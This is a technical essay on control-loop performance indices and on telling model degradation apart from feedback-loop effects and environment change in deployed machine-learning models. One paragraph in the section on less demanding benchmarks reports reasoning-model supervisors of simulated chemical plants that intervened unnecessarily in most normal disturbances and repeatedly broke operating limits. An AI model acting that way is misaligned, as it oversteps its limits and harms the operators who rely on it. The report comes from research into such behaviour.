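Estimates from a single stretch of records can be quite unreliable. In *On Evaluating Control Performance on Large Data Sets*, Horch and Heiber calculated the index for 20 control loops in a pulp mill, using 424 batches of data collected once a day for more than a year. One loop that generally behaved well had very poor values in some batches, and another loop's values covered the whole range from best to worst. They concluded that the index is very useful as an average over many batches, but that single values may mislead. Each batch held about 1,200 readings, taken once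 per second for twenty minutes. A service that records one figure a day would need more than three years to collect that many, and its users would be unlikely to stay the same for that long. Hourly figures would help if reviewers could supply them, but the delay would then be about 48 periods and the analyst would have to estimate 47 weights.

How a plant stores its records can also distort the result. Dumont and colleagues compared the raw readings from one loop with the plant's archived version, which saved space by dropping small changes and filling the gaps with straight lines. The variance of the error was 32.15 in the raw data and 53.85 in the archive. Logs of a deployed model that keep only rounded or sampled values could distort results in a similar way.

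### Less demanding benchmarks

Minimum variance control is often too aggressive to be a sensible goal. If the moderation service raised g from 0.8 to 1, its output variance would drop by less than 3 per cent, from 1.69 to 1.64, while the variance of its threshold settings would rise by 56 per cent, from 0.73 to 1.14. Users would see the rules shift more from day to day for almost no gain in accuracy. In a factory, the extra movement wears out valves. In *Performance assessment of feedback controller output and process output*, Ye notes that minimum variance control is also sensitive to changes in the process, and proposes an index that includes the controller's effort as well as the output's variance.

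AI controllers raise the same issue. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) tested reasoning models as supervisors of simulated chemical processes. A supervisor could prevent nearly every emergency shutdown and still intervene in two thirds of normal disturbances, break operating limits repeatedly, and lose product. The paper recommends reporting unnecessary interventions as well as shutdowns.

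The kind of controller in use may also be unable to reach the minimum variance. Suppose the moderation service used the cruder rule u(t) = −K·y(t), reacting to the latest error and ignoring earlier settings that had not yet taken effect. The best value of K, about 0.52, gives a variance of 1.91 and an η of 0.14. Huang writes in *Multivariate Statistical Methods For Control Loop Performance Assessment* that a controller that does badly against minimum variance "is not necessarily a poor controller". Lahti left the index out of the engine monitor for this reason, and because it was more complicated to program than the alternatives. The engines use PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which respond to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. *Control performance monitoring*, a review of the field, discusses benchmarks that a PID controller could reach, but Harris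 and Seppala point out that calculating such a limit requires a model of the process.

Two modified indices make the benchmark more lenient without requiring a process model. The extended-horizon index counts more of the weights as acceptable:

η(b+h) = 1 − (1 + ψ1² + … + ψ(b+h−1)²) / (1 + ψ1² + ψ2² + …)

The extended horizon index is the share of today's variance that was predictable b + h periods ago. With h = 0 it is the ordinary Harris index. With h = 5 in the moderation service, it measures only errors that were predictable a week ahead. When h is above 0, the sum in the numerator includes weights that the controller can affect, so the index no longer measures the distance from the best achievable performance.

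The user-defined index of Horch and Isaksson, in *A modified index for control performance assessment*, allows errors to die away gradually after the delay instead of requiring them to vanish at once. The user chooses a rate υ between 0 and 1, and the reference variance becomes

σmod² = (1 + ψ1² + … + ψ(b−1)² + ψ(b−1)²·υ²/(1 − υ²))σa²

Performance is then the ratio σy²/σmod², where 1 means that the loop performs exactly as well as the user specified. According to Dumont and colleagues, Horch found υ = 0.5 reasonable in most situations. In the moderation service, this value allows 0.8 of a shock to remain on the second day, 0.4 on the third, 0.2 on the fourth and so on, which raises the reference variance from 1.64 to 1.85.

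| Event | η (two days) | η (seven days) | σy²/σmod² (υ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy service | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Correction stops | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.50 |
| Shocks grow | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Disturbance lasts longer | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.57 |

The healthy service passes comfortably on the user-defined index, but this index is no better than the original at distinguishing a failed mechanism from a longer-lasting disturbance. Using the two horizons together does distinguish them here. If the correction stops, the errors are predictable two days ahead but hardly at all a week ahead, while the longer-lasting disturbance is visible at both horizons. The seven-day index alone would therefore miss the stopped correction almost completely. Harris and Seppala report that practitioners have solved many diagnostic problems by calculating the index at more than one horizon. *Performance assessment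 and diagnosis of refinery control loops* recommends choosing the horizon so that the index responds to the persistent signals that harm performance, and suggests default values for refineries, where nobody has time to tune the settings for each loop. A moderation team would have to decide for itself how many days an error may last before it matters.

Huang's thesis goes further and uses a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest achievable output variance for each level of control effort. This addresses the objection about aggressiveness, but it generally requires a complete model of the process, and therefore the experiments that the Harris index was meant to avoid. Some operators instead use a historical benchmark, comparing a loop with its own past record, which requires no theory of the optimum.

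### Delay, constraints and nonlinearity

The delay is the only fact about the process that the analyst has to supply. Dumont and colleagues say that the figure need not be very accurate in practice, and describe a way to estimate it from the output's response to a change of target. That may be true for a factory loop whose delay spans many readings, but it is not true for the moderation service. An analyst who took the delay to be one day instead of two would calculate an η of 0.41 for the healthy service, which is the correct figure for a service with no correction. One who took it to be three days would calculate 0.26 instead of 0.41 after the correction had stopped. The analyst can at least check the delay in the service's release log, an option that many factories lack.

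The delay can also change. Suppose slower testing means that a new setting now takes three days to reach users. The service accounts for the longer delay when it calculates D(t), but still applies −0.512D(t). The variance rises from 1.69 to 2.05. η rises to 0.20 if the analyst still assumes a two-day delay, but falls to zero if the analyst updates the delay, because 0.512 happens to be exactly the right coefficient for three days. In the second case, the index improves even though the slower release process has degraded the correction mechanism. Operators should therefore track σmv² alongside η, since a longer delay raises the minimum variance.

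The target must also stay constant, or the analyst must treat changes to it separately. During steady running, the temperature controller in Thornhill and colleagues' tank had an η between 0.01 and 0.09, depending on its settings. When they changed the target temperature, the same settings gave values between 0.24 and 0.59. If a moderation service rewrites its policy and so changes its target for wrong removals, it should analyse the weeks of adjustment separately from ordinary weeks.

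Some processes cannot reach the minimum variance with any stable controller, for instance because they first respond in the wrong direction. Harris and Seppala describe a higher bound for these processes, but estimating it from routine records requires knowing more about the process than its delay. The closed-loop equation no longer holds when the controller reaches a limit on its actions. For example, if company policy sets a minimum for the threshold, the correction stops following the disturbance once the threshold reaches that minimum. Harris and Seppala recommend recording when the limits were active and including the actions in the time-series model for those periods. For a controller that keeps running into different limits, they suggest that it may matter more to check whether it is meeting its overall aims.

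A sticking valve can make a control loop oscillate indefinitely. Dumont and colleagues regard the Harris index as invalid in such a loop and recommend testing for oscillation before calculating the index.

Nonlinearity is the most serious difficulty for a deployed classifier because it can break the invariance property. A stricter threshold makes more borderline posts liable to removal, so a sudden wave of angry but harmless posts causes more wrong removals than it would under a lenient one. The effect of a new shock then depends on the threshold the service chose two days earlier, and the part of the variance that was supposed to be independent of the controller no longer is. Harris and Seppala's remedy is to treat the process as linear near each operating point and analyse the records from different operating points separately. That is reasonable while the threshold moves within a narrow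 range, though it leaves even fewer days of records for each estimate.

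## Industrial evidence on separating controller faults from changed disturbances

Around 2000, the control-systems company Honeywell applied an index of this kind to thousands of working loops. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller report the results for 26,000 PID controllers across process industries such as oil refining, papermaking and chemicals. The index combined the minimum variance benchmark with a measure of oscillation, and Honeywell tuned it for each type of measurement, such as flow or pressure. It rated 16 per cent of the controllers excellent, 16 per cent acceptable, 22 per cent fair and 10 per cent poor. The other 36 per cent were effectively open-loop, because an operator had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit for much of the record. This was normal for some of them, such as controllers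 needed only during start-up.

Later figures are similar. *Identifying and Fixing Control Loop Problems* (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019) reports that, on average, 40 per cent of industrial loops perform satisfactorily. Edgar, in *Performance monitoring and tuning controllers*, found that 40 per cent of a set of semiconductor etching processes scored above 0.9 on an index where 1 is best, and the rest were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.8. When he tracked the index over a moving window of 50 batches, it often dropped suddenly partway through.

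These surveys show that engineers can rank thousands of loops from routine records, but they don't show how often a low rank means a faulty controller. Honeywell's interviews with more than twenty managers, engineers and technicians at eight sites suggest that it often does not. Many problems came from the process outside the controller, and retuning solved only a small proportion of them. At one site, a team looking for gas leaks tightened the packing around leaky valves. Weeks later, operators complained that the loops had become sluggish, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing.

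Testing the hardware directly does not always settle the cause either, because a test can find a real fault that is not causing the poor performance. At the Engen refinery in Durban, engineers ran physical tests on the valves of seven problem controllers. All seven valves exceeded the 1 per cent limit for sticking and slack, but later repairs suggested that only three of them were limiting performance.

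### A sticking valve and its neighbours

Thornhill and colleagues showed in a tank experiment that a different disturbance could by itself raise η from 0.15 to 0.97. They also analysed a real fault at an Eastman Chemical Company plant, where a sticking valve had started an oscillation that repeated every 330 readings and spread to many parts of the plant. They calculated the index for five loops before and after the repair. The values here follow the earlier convention, in which 0 is best.

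| Loop | η before repair | η after repair |
|---|---|---|
| A (level) | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| B (flow) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| C (flow) | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| D (level) | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| E (flow) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Loops A, C and D improved greatly after the valve was repaired. The oscillation had never affected loop B, and loop E had a second disturbance, a series of short spikes, which the repair did not remove. The index identified the poorly performing loops but could not trace the problem to the valve.

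The oscillation was a changed disturbance for any loop it reached from elsewhere, but it was degradation for the plant as a whole, because a part had failed. An analyst therefore has to decide where the monitored system ends before asking which of the two has occurred. The same decision arises when a deployed model receives bad data from another team's software.

### Comparing a loop with its own past

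A historical benchmark compares current performance with a period that engineers regard as good. In its simplest form, it is the output variance in that period divided by the output variance now, so a value below 1 means performance has got worse. The analyst does not need to know the delay or have a model of the process.

The weakness of the historical benchmark is that the good period had its own disturbances. In the moderation service, the variance rose from 1.69 to 2.78 whether the correction stopped or the shocks grew, so the benchmark is 0.61 in both cases. A badly chosen reference period can even hide a failure. Suppose the operators choose an election campaign as the good period, when the service worked well but large shocks kept the variance at 2.78. If the shocks return to their usual size after the election and the correction fails, the variance is still 2.78 and the benchmark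 is exactly 1.

In *Assessment of Control System Performance*, Xu (2007) derives benchmarks for a fixed controller whose disturbances change over time. With these benchmarks, the analyst need not judge the controller by a single period's disturbance, but must still describe the disturbances it faces.

Engineers can also apply the historical comparison to a controller's predictions. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the process to predict how the outputs will respond to possible actions, then chooses the best sequence of actions within the plant's limits. In *Multivariate Controller Performance Analysis*, Shah, Patwardhan and Huang examined an MPC controller on an ethane-cracking furnace. Its average squared prediction error rose from 3.18 in the tests before commissioning to 175.7 in a later period that included two changes in the furnace's feed rate.

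That increase looks like proof of a bad model, but Shah and colleagues show why it is not. Let G be the true effect of the controller's actions, Ĝ the effect in its model, C the controller's response to error, s the target and d the disturbance. The prediction error is then

e = [(G − Ĝ)C·s + (1 + CĜ)·d] / (1 + CG)

If the model is perfect, Ĝ equals G and the formula reduces to e = d, so the controller's prediction errors are still large when the disturbance is large.

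Other evidence suggested that the model was at fault. Its predictions for four of the outputs were about twice as large as they should have been. Based on this and their knowledge of the process, the engineers judged that the model's gains (the sizes of its predicted effects) were wrong. Tests on the running furnace gave clearly different gains, and performance became satisfactory after the engineers corrected the model. In a comparison of three furnaces, the one that still had the old model took almost 45 minutes longer to settle than the two with updated models. An initial check in the same investigation had also rated several lower-level loops as poor, but they turned out to be well tuned and exposed to rapid disturbances and changes of target.

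### Model-plant mismatch

Engineers call the difference between G and Ĝ model-plant mismatch, where the "plant" is the process under control. Separating mismatch from a changed disturbance means separating a change in the effects of the controller's actions from a change in what arrives from outside. In a hospital, the first would be a fall in the benefit of follow-up calls, and the second would be a sicker group of patients. Mismatch often develops while the controller's software stays the same, for instance because a catalyst loses strength, so this distinction is not quite the same as the one between degradation and environment change.

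The distinction matters because the repairs differ in cost. A new process model usually requires an experiment that disturbs production. Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost at $250 to $1,000 per input-output pair, excluding lost production, and a large controller has hundreds of pairs. If only the disturbance has changed, recalculating how the controller estimates it may be enough. Li and Qin write in *Drill-down diagnosis of deficient models in MPC* that an industrial MPC system usually needs maintenance within a year.

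Li and Qin compare a controller's prediction errors with the smallest errors that its data would allow. Their index is 1 for a perfect model and falls towards 0 as the model gets worse. In their simulation of a distillation column, the index for the second of two outputs was 1.00 when both the process model and the disturbance model were right. It fell to 0.66 when only the disturbance model was wrong, and to 0.61 when the process model also had errors of 20 to 40 per cent. Almost all of the fall came from the disturbance model, so a value of about 0.6 would not justify an expensive experiment. A severe error in the process model lowered the index to 0.12, which made it easier to detect.

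### The order of the prediction errors

Harrison and Qin (2009), in *Discriminating between disturbance and process model mismatch in model predictive control*, use the pattern of prediction errors rather than their size to tell a wrong disturbance model from a wrong process model. Their method uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next output, compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects its estimate of the state of the process. The gap between measurement and prediction is called the innovation. If the filter's assumptions are right, successive innovations are uncorrelated because the filter has already used everything predictable, so autocorrelation among them shows that an assumption is wrong. Harrison and Qin then use the order of the autocorrelation, roughly how complex a model it takes to describe it, to determine which of the two models is wrong. They demonstrated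 the method on one process with a single input and output and on one with several.

Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca (2013), in *Application of a Method to Diagnose the Source of Performance Degradation*, use a closely related rule, which a small example can explain. Suppose the output is y(t) = b·u(t−1) + d(t), and the controller's model has b̂ in place of b. If d̂(t) is the controller's forecast of the disturbance, its prediction error is

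e(t) = (b − b̂)·u(t−1) + d(t) − d̂(t)

Actions contribute to the prediction errors when b̂ is wrong. When b̂ is right, the action term disappears, though a poor disturbance forecast still leaves errors that follow a pattern over time. Pannocchia and colleagues therefore fit a model from actions to prediction errors, using a method that allows for feedback. If the simplest adequate model has order zero, meaning it needs no memory of past actions, the disturbance estimate is at fault. A higher order means the process model is wrong.

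The method requires the controller's own predictions as well as its actions and the measured outputs. Pannocchia and colleagues tested it on a detailed simulation of a crude oil distillation unit with 14 inputs and 25 outputs, using data that included target changes. The controller's model came from an operating point that the unit had since left. The method correctly identified the need for a new process model, which reduced the quantity that the controller tries to minimise by 80 per cent. Recalculating only the disturbance estimate, an easier repair, reduced it by about 36 per cent. Because the wrong repair also helped, an improvement after a repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind it was right.

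The process model in this test was certain to be wrong, so only one diagnosis was possible. The unit was also nonlinear while the controller's model was linear, so the prediction errors remained strongly autocorrelated even after the repair. In such a plant, the method would keep reporting a mismatch no matter how often engineers replaced one linear model with another.

### Partial correlations between errors and actions

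A large controller may contain dozens of small models, one for each input-output pair, and usually only a few of them are wrong. *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, by Badwe, Shah and colleagues, presents a four-step procedure for finding those few. Simple correlations between prediction errors and inputs are misleading because the controller moves several inputs together and each of them also responds to the disturbance.

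1. Choose a period in which the targets changed often enough.
2. Estimate the part of each input that the target changes explain, which is free of the disturbance.
3. Remove from that part, and from the prediction error, whatever the other inputs can explain.
4. Correlate what is left of the input with what is left of the error.

In a simulated process with three inputs and three outputs, researchers halved the first input's modelled effect on two of the outputs. Across 1,440 readings, the partial correlations were 0.38 and 0.40 for the two faulty input-output pairs and at most 0.08 for the other seven. The ordinary correlations were strongest, at −0.88 and −0.87, for the third input, whose models were all correct, so an engineer relying on ordinary correlations would have replaced the wrong models.

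Badwe and colleagues then analysed 2,000 readings from a unit that removes sulphur from kerosene at Suncor's oil sands plant in Alberta, where the controller had been performing badly since late 2006. The partial correlations identified two of the controller's models as badly wrong. Another team had used commercial software to estimate new models from the same data, and the same two models differed most clearly from the new estimates. That team concluded that some of the controller's gains had the wrong sign, so it predicted that outputs would rise when they would fall. This is the strongest industrial result for any of the three methods, although the two analyses used the same records and could share an error.

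The method fails if the targets never change. As in the cruise control example, the prediction error is then a fixed function of the input, determined only by the controller, whether or not the model is right. Badwe and colleagues consider the need for changing targets easy to meet, because a higher-level program in most MPC systems regularly calculates new ones. But Shah and colleagues observed that when this program runs as often as the controller, its targets can be strongly correlated with the measurements. The targets would then no longer come from outside the loop, and the second step would not remove the disturbance.

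Badwe and colleagues also intend their method for cases where engineers have already established that mismatch is the main cause of poor performance. The method locates the faulty models but does not measure how much they affect performance, and even a very poor model may reduce a controller's performance only slightly.

### Separate estimates of process and noise

Lu and colleagues try to model the process without target changes. They first fit a long regression to the routine records, which gives a model of the noise, their term for the disturbance. They filter the records with this noise model, then fit the process model to the filtered data. They repeat the calculation in a moving window to get a series of process models and a series of noise models.

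These estimates vary too much to compare directly with the controller's model, so Lu and colleagues train two one-class support vector machines on data from a period they believe was free of mismatch. Each machine learns a boundary around normal examples, one for process models and the other for noise models, and needs no examples of faults. The method raises an alarm only if 95 per cent of the windows in the last two hours fall outside the boundary.

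They tested this on a simulated paper machine that ran for 15 hours with a constant target. They changed the noise after 7 hours and doubled the effect of the input after 11. Both changes visibly increased the variation in the paper's weight. The noise monitor detected the first change, and the process monitor raised an alarm only after the second. In *Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection*, Lu, Forbes and colleagues extended the test to a simulated machine with three inputs and three outputs. They doubled the effects in two input-output pairs at different times, and the scores fell only for those pairs.

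These are the clearest separations of the two causes, but they come from simulations in which the researchers chose both changes. The method relies on several conditions:

- The analyst knows the delay, at least approximately.
- The controller is complex or nonlinear enough to make routine records informative.
- The training period contains no mismatch.

The last condition has the same weakness as the historical benchmark, because a fault already present during training is treated as normal. Lu and colleagues also point out that paper machines often change grade daily and that each change requires new training data. Each training period gave them so few estimates that they generated more by sampling at random from the distribution of the ones they had.

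A controller may need attention even when the process monitor raises no alarm. Some controllers, including minimum variance controllers, rely on a model of the disturbance as well as one of the process. For these, Lu and colleagues recommend also letting a change in the noise trigger a new experiment. The moderation service is such a controller, since it needed retuning when disputes among its users began to last longer.

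### Conditions that plants meet and AI deployments often do not

In a plant, the delay is often short and stable. Desborough and Miller say that the vast majority of process measurements respond quickly, and the delay in the first simulated paper machine was 17 readings, or 85 seconds. The effects of a deployed model arrive over a much wider range of times, so no single delay describes them all. A follow-up call may prevent a readmission the next day or three weeks later, and clinicians may take months to change how far they trust a score.

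Plants are also close to linear over the narrow range in which a good controller keeps them. The methods of Pannocchia, Badwe and Lu all fit linear models, and the distillation test showed the effect of a poor linear approximation. A risk score with a cut-off is not linear, and the people who act on it add nonlinearity, for example when staff on a busy ward stop making calls altogether.

Measurements are far more frequent in industrial plants. Lu and colleagues' first training period lasted three hours and contained 2,160 readings. A hospital that counted readmissions once a day would need almost six years to collect as many.

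## Separating model, loop and environment in a deployed model

A company can keep a copy of the model it launched and use it to score today's cases, whereas the operators of a furnace can't run last year's catalyst on today's feed. The company can also score people whom the model's outputs never reached. It can use these comparisons to work out how much of a rise in errors comes from a worse model, the feedback loop and the outside world. This method builds on a theory of how predictions change the data used to judge them.

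### Performative prediction

Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced that distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

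PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, such as its squared error, on a single case z.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data this model produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A stable model may not be optimal, because a different model would have produced different data.

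Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe a loan. Suppose a lender divides applicants into a riskier group (X = 1) and a safer one (X = −1), and predicts that an applicant will default with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is half the difference between the two groups' default rates before anyone uses the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. It is positive here because the lender charges more interest when the predicted risk is higher, which makes default more likely. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the riskier group defaults 70 per cent of the time before deployment, and a model trained on those records has θ = 0.2. Once the lender acts on the model, the gap between the groups widens. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε),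 or about 0.33.

| Model | θ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Launch model, before anyone acts on it | 0.20 | 0.210 |
| Launch model in use | 0.20 | 0.194 |
| Stable model in use | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Optimal model in use | 0.33 | 0.183 |

The stable model looks healthy on any ordinary monitoring report. It predicts that 75 per cent of the riskier group will default, and 75 per cent do. Its error is lower than at launch, and retraining leaves it unchanged. Yet the higher interest rates have raised that group's default rate by five percentage points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal using the data it induces. The optimal model would not be better for borrowers either, because performative risk measures how predictable outcomes are, not how good they are for anyone. That model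 predicts a default rate of 83 per cent when the true rate is 77, since exaggerating the risk makes defaults easier to predict.

ε is negative if the feedback prevents what the model predicts, as follow-up care prevents readmissions. With ε = −0.2, the launch model's error rises from 0.210 to 0.226 when people start to act on its predictions, and retraining lowers θ from 0.20 to about 0.17.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable if the distribution map is discontinuous. A cut-off can cause a discontinuity when many people have the same score, because a slight change in the model can then move them all across the cut-off at once.

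The theory leaves out environment change because Perdomo and colleagues assume a fixed map from the deployed model to the data distribution. Under this assumption, using the same model in January and in June must produce the same distribution. Gower-Winter and colleagues relax it by letting the next distribution depend on the deployed model and also drift for other reasons. A benchmark for a deployed model needs to include both the model's influence and drift from other sources.

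### A split into three terms

The following split is derived from these definitions and is not an established standard. Let R(t; θ, h) be the loss at time t of model θ on data produced by deployment history h, the record of which models' outputs people have acted on so far. R extends what Perdomo and colleagues call decoupled performative risk, the loss of one model on data that results from deploying another. R also depends on time, and it uses the whole history because the effects of old outputs can persist.

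Let θ0 be the launch model, θt the current model, h the actual history and h0 a history in which nobody acted on either model. The change since launch is then the sum of three terms:

Model term = R(t; θt, h) − R(t; θ0, h)

Loop term = R(t; θ0, h) − R(t; θ0, h0)

Environment term = R(t; θ0, h0) − R(0; θ0, h0)

The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the current model's loss today minus the launch model's loss at launch.

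Take a hypothetical music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel within a month. The service offers a discount to the subscribers it flags, except in a randomly chosen holdout population that never receives these offers. A year after launch, the service has four error rates:

| Measurement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Launch model at launch, before any offers | 10% |
| Current model on today's traffic | 16% |
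| Launch model, run silently on today's traffic | 13% |
| Launch model, run silently in the holdout | 11% |

Silent running differs from a canary release because nobody sees or acts on a silent model's predictions. In a canary release, a new version's outputs reach a small share of users and can affect what they do.

The model term is 16 − 13 = 3 points. On the same subscribers, the current version makes more mistakes than the one it replaced, perhaps because engineers retrained it on records in which discounts had kept many unhappy subscribers from leaving. The loop term is 13 − 11 = 2 points. Some flagged subscribers may have taken the discount and stayed. The environment term is 11 − 10 = 1 point. The launch model has become slightly less accurate even where no offers went out, which a competitor's new price could explain.

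Restoring the launch model would at first remove the 3 points. The later effect is harder to predict, because the service would then make offers to different people, which would change the data again. The 2 points from the loop may need no repair, since they may be a by-product of successful offers. The loop can also reduce error, as it did in the lending example. If it lowered the streaming model's error by 3 points while a bad update raised it by 3, the total would not change, so a control chart would not reveal the bad update.

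Two kinds of degradation can be mistaken for environment change. If the service never updates its model, the model term is zero by definition, so errors caused by an outdated model count as environment change, even if the team responsible for retraining has stopped doing its job. A data fault is also counted in the environment term if both versions read the same broken table, because both then get worse in the holdout too. Archiving the launch version's data-processing code along with the model helps with faults introduced later in that code, but not with faults further upstream.

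The holdout also has to be large. With 1,000 subscribers, an error rate of 11 per cent has a standard error of about 1 point, which is as large as the environment term. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.3 points. The model term needs fewer cases because both versions score the same subscribers, which cancels much of the chance variation.

### What breaks the split

Spillover into the holdout shifts some of the loop's effect from the loop term to the environment term. If subscribers pass discount codes to friends in the holdout, and this exposes the holdout to half of the loop's effect, the launch model's error rate there will be 12 per cent instead of 11. The service would then attribute 1 point to the loop and 2 to the environment. The model term would still be 3 points, because it doesn't use the holdout.

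The terms also depend on the order in which the analyst removes the influences. Suppose the service runs its current model silently in the holdout and finds an error rate of 12 per cent. Removing the loop first gives a loop term of 16 − 12 = 4 and a model term of 12 − 11 = 1. The total is still 6, but more of it is now attributed to the loop and less to the model. Both calculations are correct, because two of the points come from the current model and the loop acting together, not from either alone. The current model does almost as well as the old one on subscribers who received no offers, but much worse on those whose behaviour the offers may have changed.

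Averaging over all possible orders, as Shapley values do in game theory, is a remedy that is only partly possible here, because some orders require the launch model's loss on launch-day data already shaped by a year of offers, and no such data exist. Comparing the versions on today's traffic first is useful in practice because it shows whether switching back would help now. A service that can make the fifth measurement should report both orders.

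Missing labels (outcomes that nobody records) cause a different problem. If a lender's current model rejects an applicant whom the launch model would have accepted, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid. The two versions disagree about these cases, so the model term leaves out much of what it should measure. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) traces the problem to diagnostic testing, where a test's result can determine whether a patient gets the biopsy that would show if the test was right. Labels also arrive late, so all of today's error rates should come from subscribers scored in the same period, once their outcomes are known.

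Prediction-powered inference can reduce the cost of labelling by combining a few true labels with many predicted by a model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends it to settings where deployment changes the data, and evaluates it on simulated data, partly simulated educational data and a system that routes queries among language models and updates itself. Lower labelling costs don't help when a decision prevented the outcome, because there is then no true label to collect.

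In conversations and agent tasks, silent running works only for comparing single answers. An archived chatbot can answer a user's latest message, but the user's next message will respond to what the current chatbot wrote. Comparing longer exchanges requires giving some users the old version.

### Methods that attribute a change in performance

Most published methods instead divide a fall in performance between a change in the inputs and a change in how outcomes depend on them. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) give the example of a model that predicts employment from census data. It was 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can only be compared for kinds of people who are common in both states. Cai and colleagues therefore construct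 a shared distribution that gives most weight to these people, and divide the change in loss into three parts.

Suppose that when the streaming service launched, half its subscribers were students, for whom the launch model had an error rate of 8 per cent, and half were families, for whom the rate was 12 per cent. Today half are families, with an error rate of 14 per cent, and half are businesses, with a rate of 12 per cent. The model's average error rate has risen from 10 to 13 per cent, but only families are present in both periods.

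- Moving from the launch population to the shared one adds 12 − 10 = 2 points, because families were always harder to predict.
- The changed relationship adds 14 − 12 = 2 points among families.
- Moving from the shared population to today's adds 13 − 14 = −1 point, because businesses are slightly easier.

Which repair to try depends on which part is large. If the first is large, the service could give families more weight in training. If the second is, it could collect new labels or inputs, and if the third is, it could gather more data on new kinds of customer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary.

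Either kind of change can come from the loop or from the environment. The discounts could have changed how families behave, but so could a competitor's price. Feedback can also change the inputs, as in Fybish and Susnjak's example of a triage model that changes which patients arrive while the medical relationship between symptoms and illness stays the same.

An average can also hide which subgroups are affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible causes into inputs and outcomes, then tests whether either has caused a large loss in any sizeable subgroup. If so, further tests look for a small set of variables that could explain it. The method lists every explanation that the tests fail to reject. Tests reject few explanations when there is little data, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small.

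In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) address the broken-table problem of distinguishing a change in the population from a fault in the pipeline that records it. Using real data from a music-streaming service, they simulated a less active population of users, a failed database join that set half the users' activity to zero, and both together. They then estimated the model's current F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without current labels. They used importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed, and optimal transport, which as used here assumes that only the recording has changed.

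| Simulated change | Error if the analyst assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right and did worse than no adjustment when the assumption was wrong. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the fault on old, labelled data and weight those data to resemble today's population. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, their estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 for an analyst who assumes no change. They also estimated how much each repair would help. In one week of a churn example with several simultaneous faults, correcting a currency error helped by far the most, but a test that ignored the changed population estimated that the correction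 would make performance slightly worse.

The method requires engineers to have found the faults already, and all the faults in the experiments were artificial. It also assumes that outcomes still depend on the unaffected inputs in the same way. Discounts violate this assumption if they make the same kind of subscriber less likely to cancel than before. In the churn example, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when cancellations nearly doubled, for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not establish.

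*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) warns that an old model's poor performance on new data doesn't show that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, because the model may be extrapolating to cases unlike any it has seen. *TRACE* (2026) allows the model to change as well as the data, which brings it closer to the model term above. It gives an upper limit on how much loss on the original population can change when a new model replaces the old one, with separate penalties for the difference between the models and the shift in inputs. But it assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *ShapShift* (2026) observes that earlier methods either give only a coarse division or rely on expert knowledge or on assumptions about causes or the form of the shift.

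All these methods compare two bodies of data, neither of which shows what would have happened without the model's outputs, and a better statistical comparison cannot supply that information. Barboza and colleagues make a related point about unobserved causes. If patients become more severely ill and nobody records severity, the association between a treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as before, and observational data alone cannot reveal this. Separating the loop from the environment therefore requires a holdout, another source of outside variation, or strong assumptions about how the loop works.

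### Estimating the loop without a holdout

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, work out what those assumptions might be. They consider an auditor who wants to know how a video platform's recommendations affect viewing but cannot run experiments on the platform. They treat the platform as a controller:

x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

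Here x is what a user watches, u is what the platform recommends, and ξ is an outside shock to viewing, such as a news event. The function g is the effect the auditor wants to estimate. In this pair of equations, h is the platform's response to viewing, not a deployment history, and r is the part of the previous recommendations that the platform carries over.

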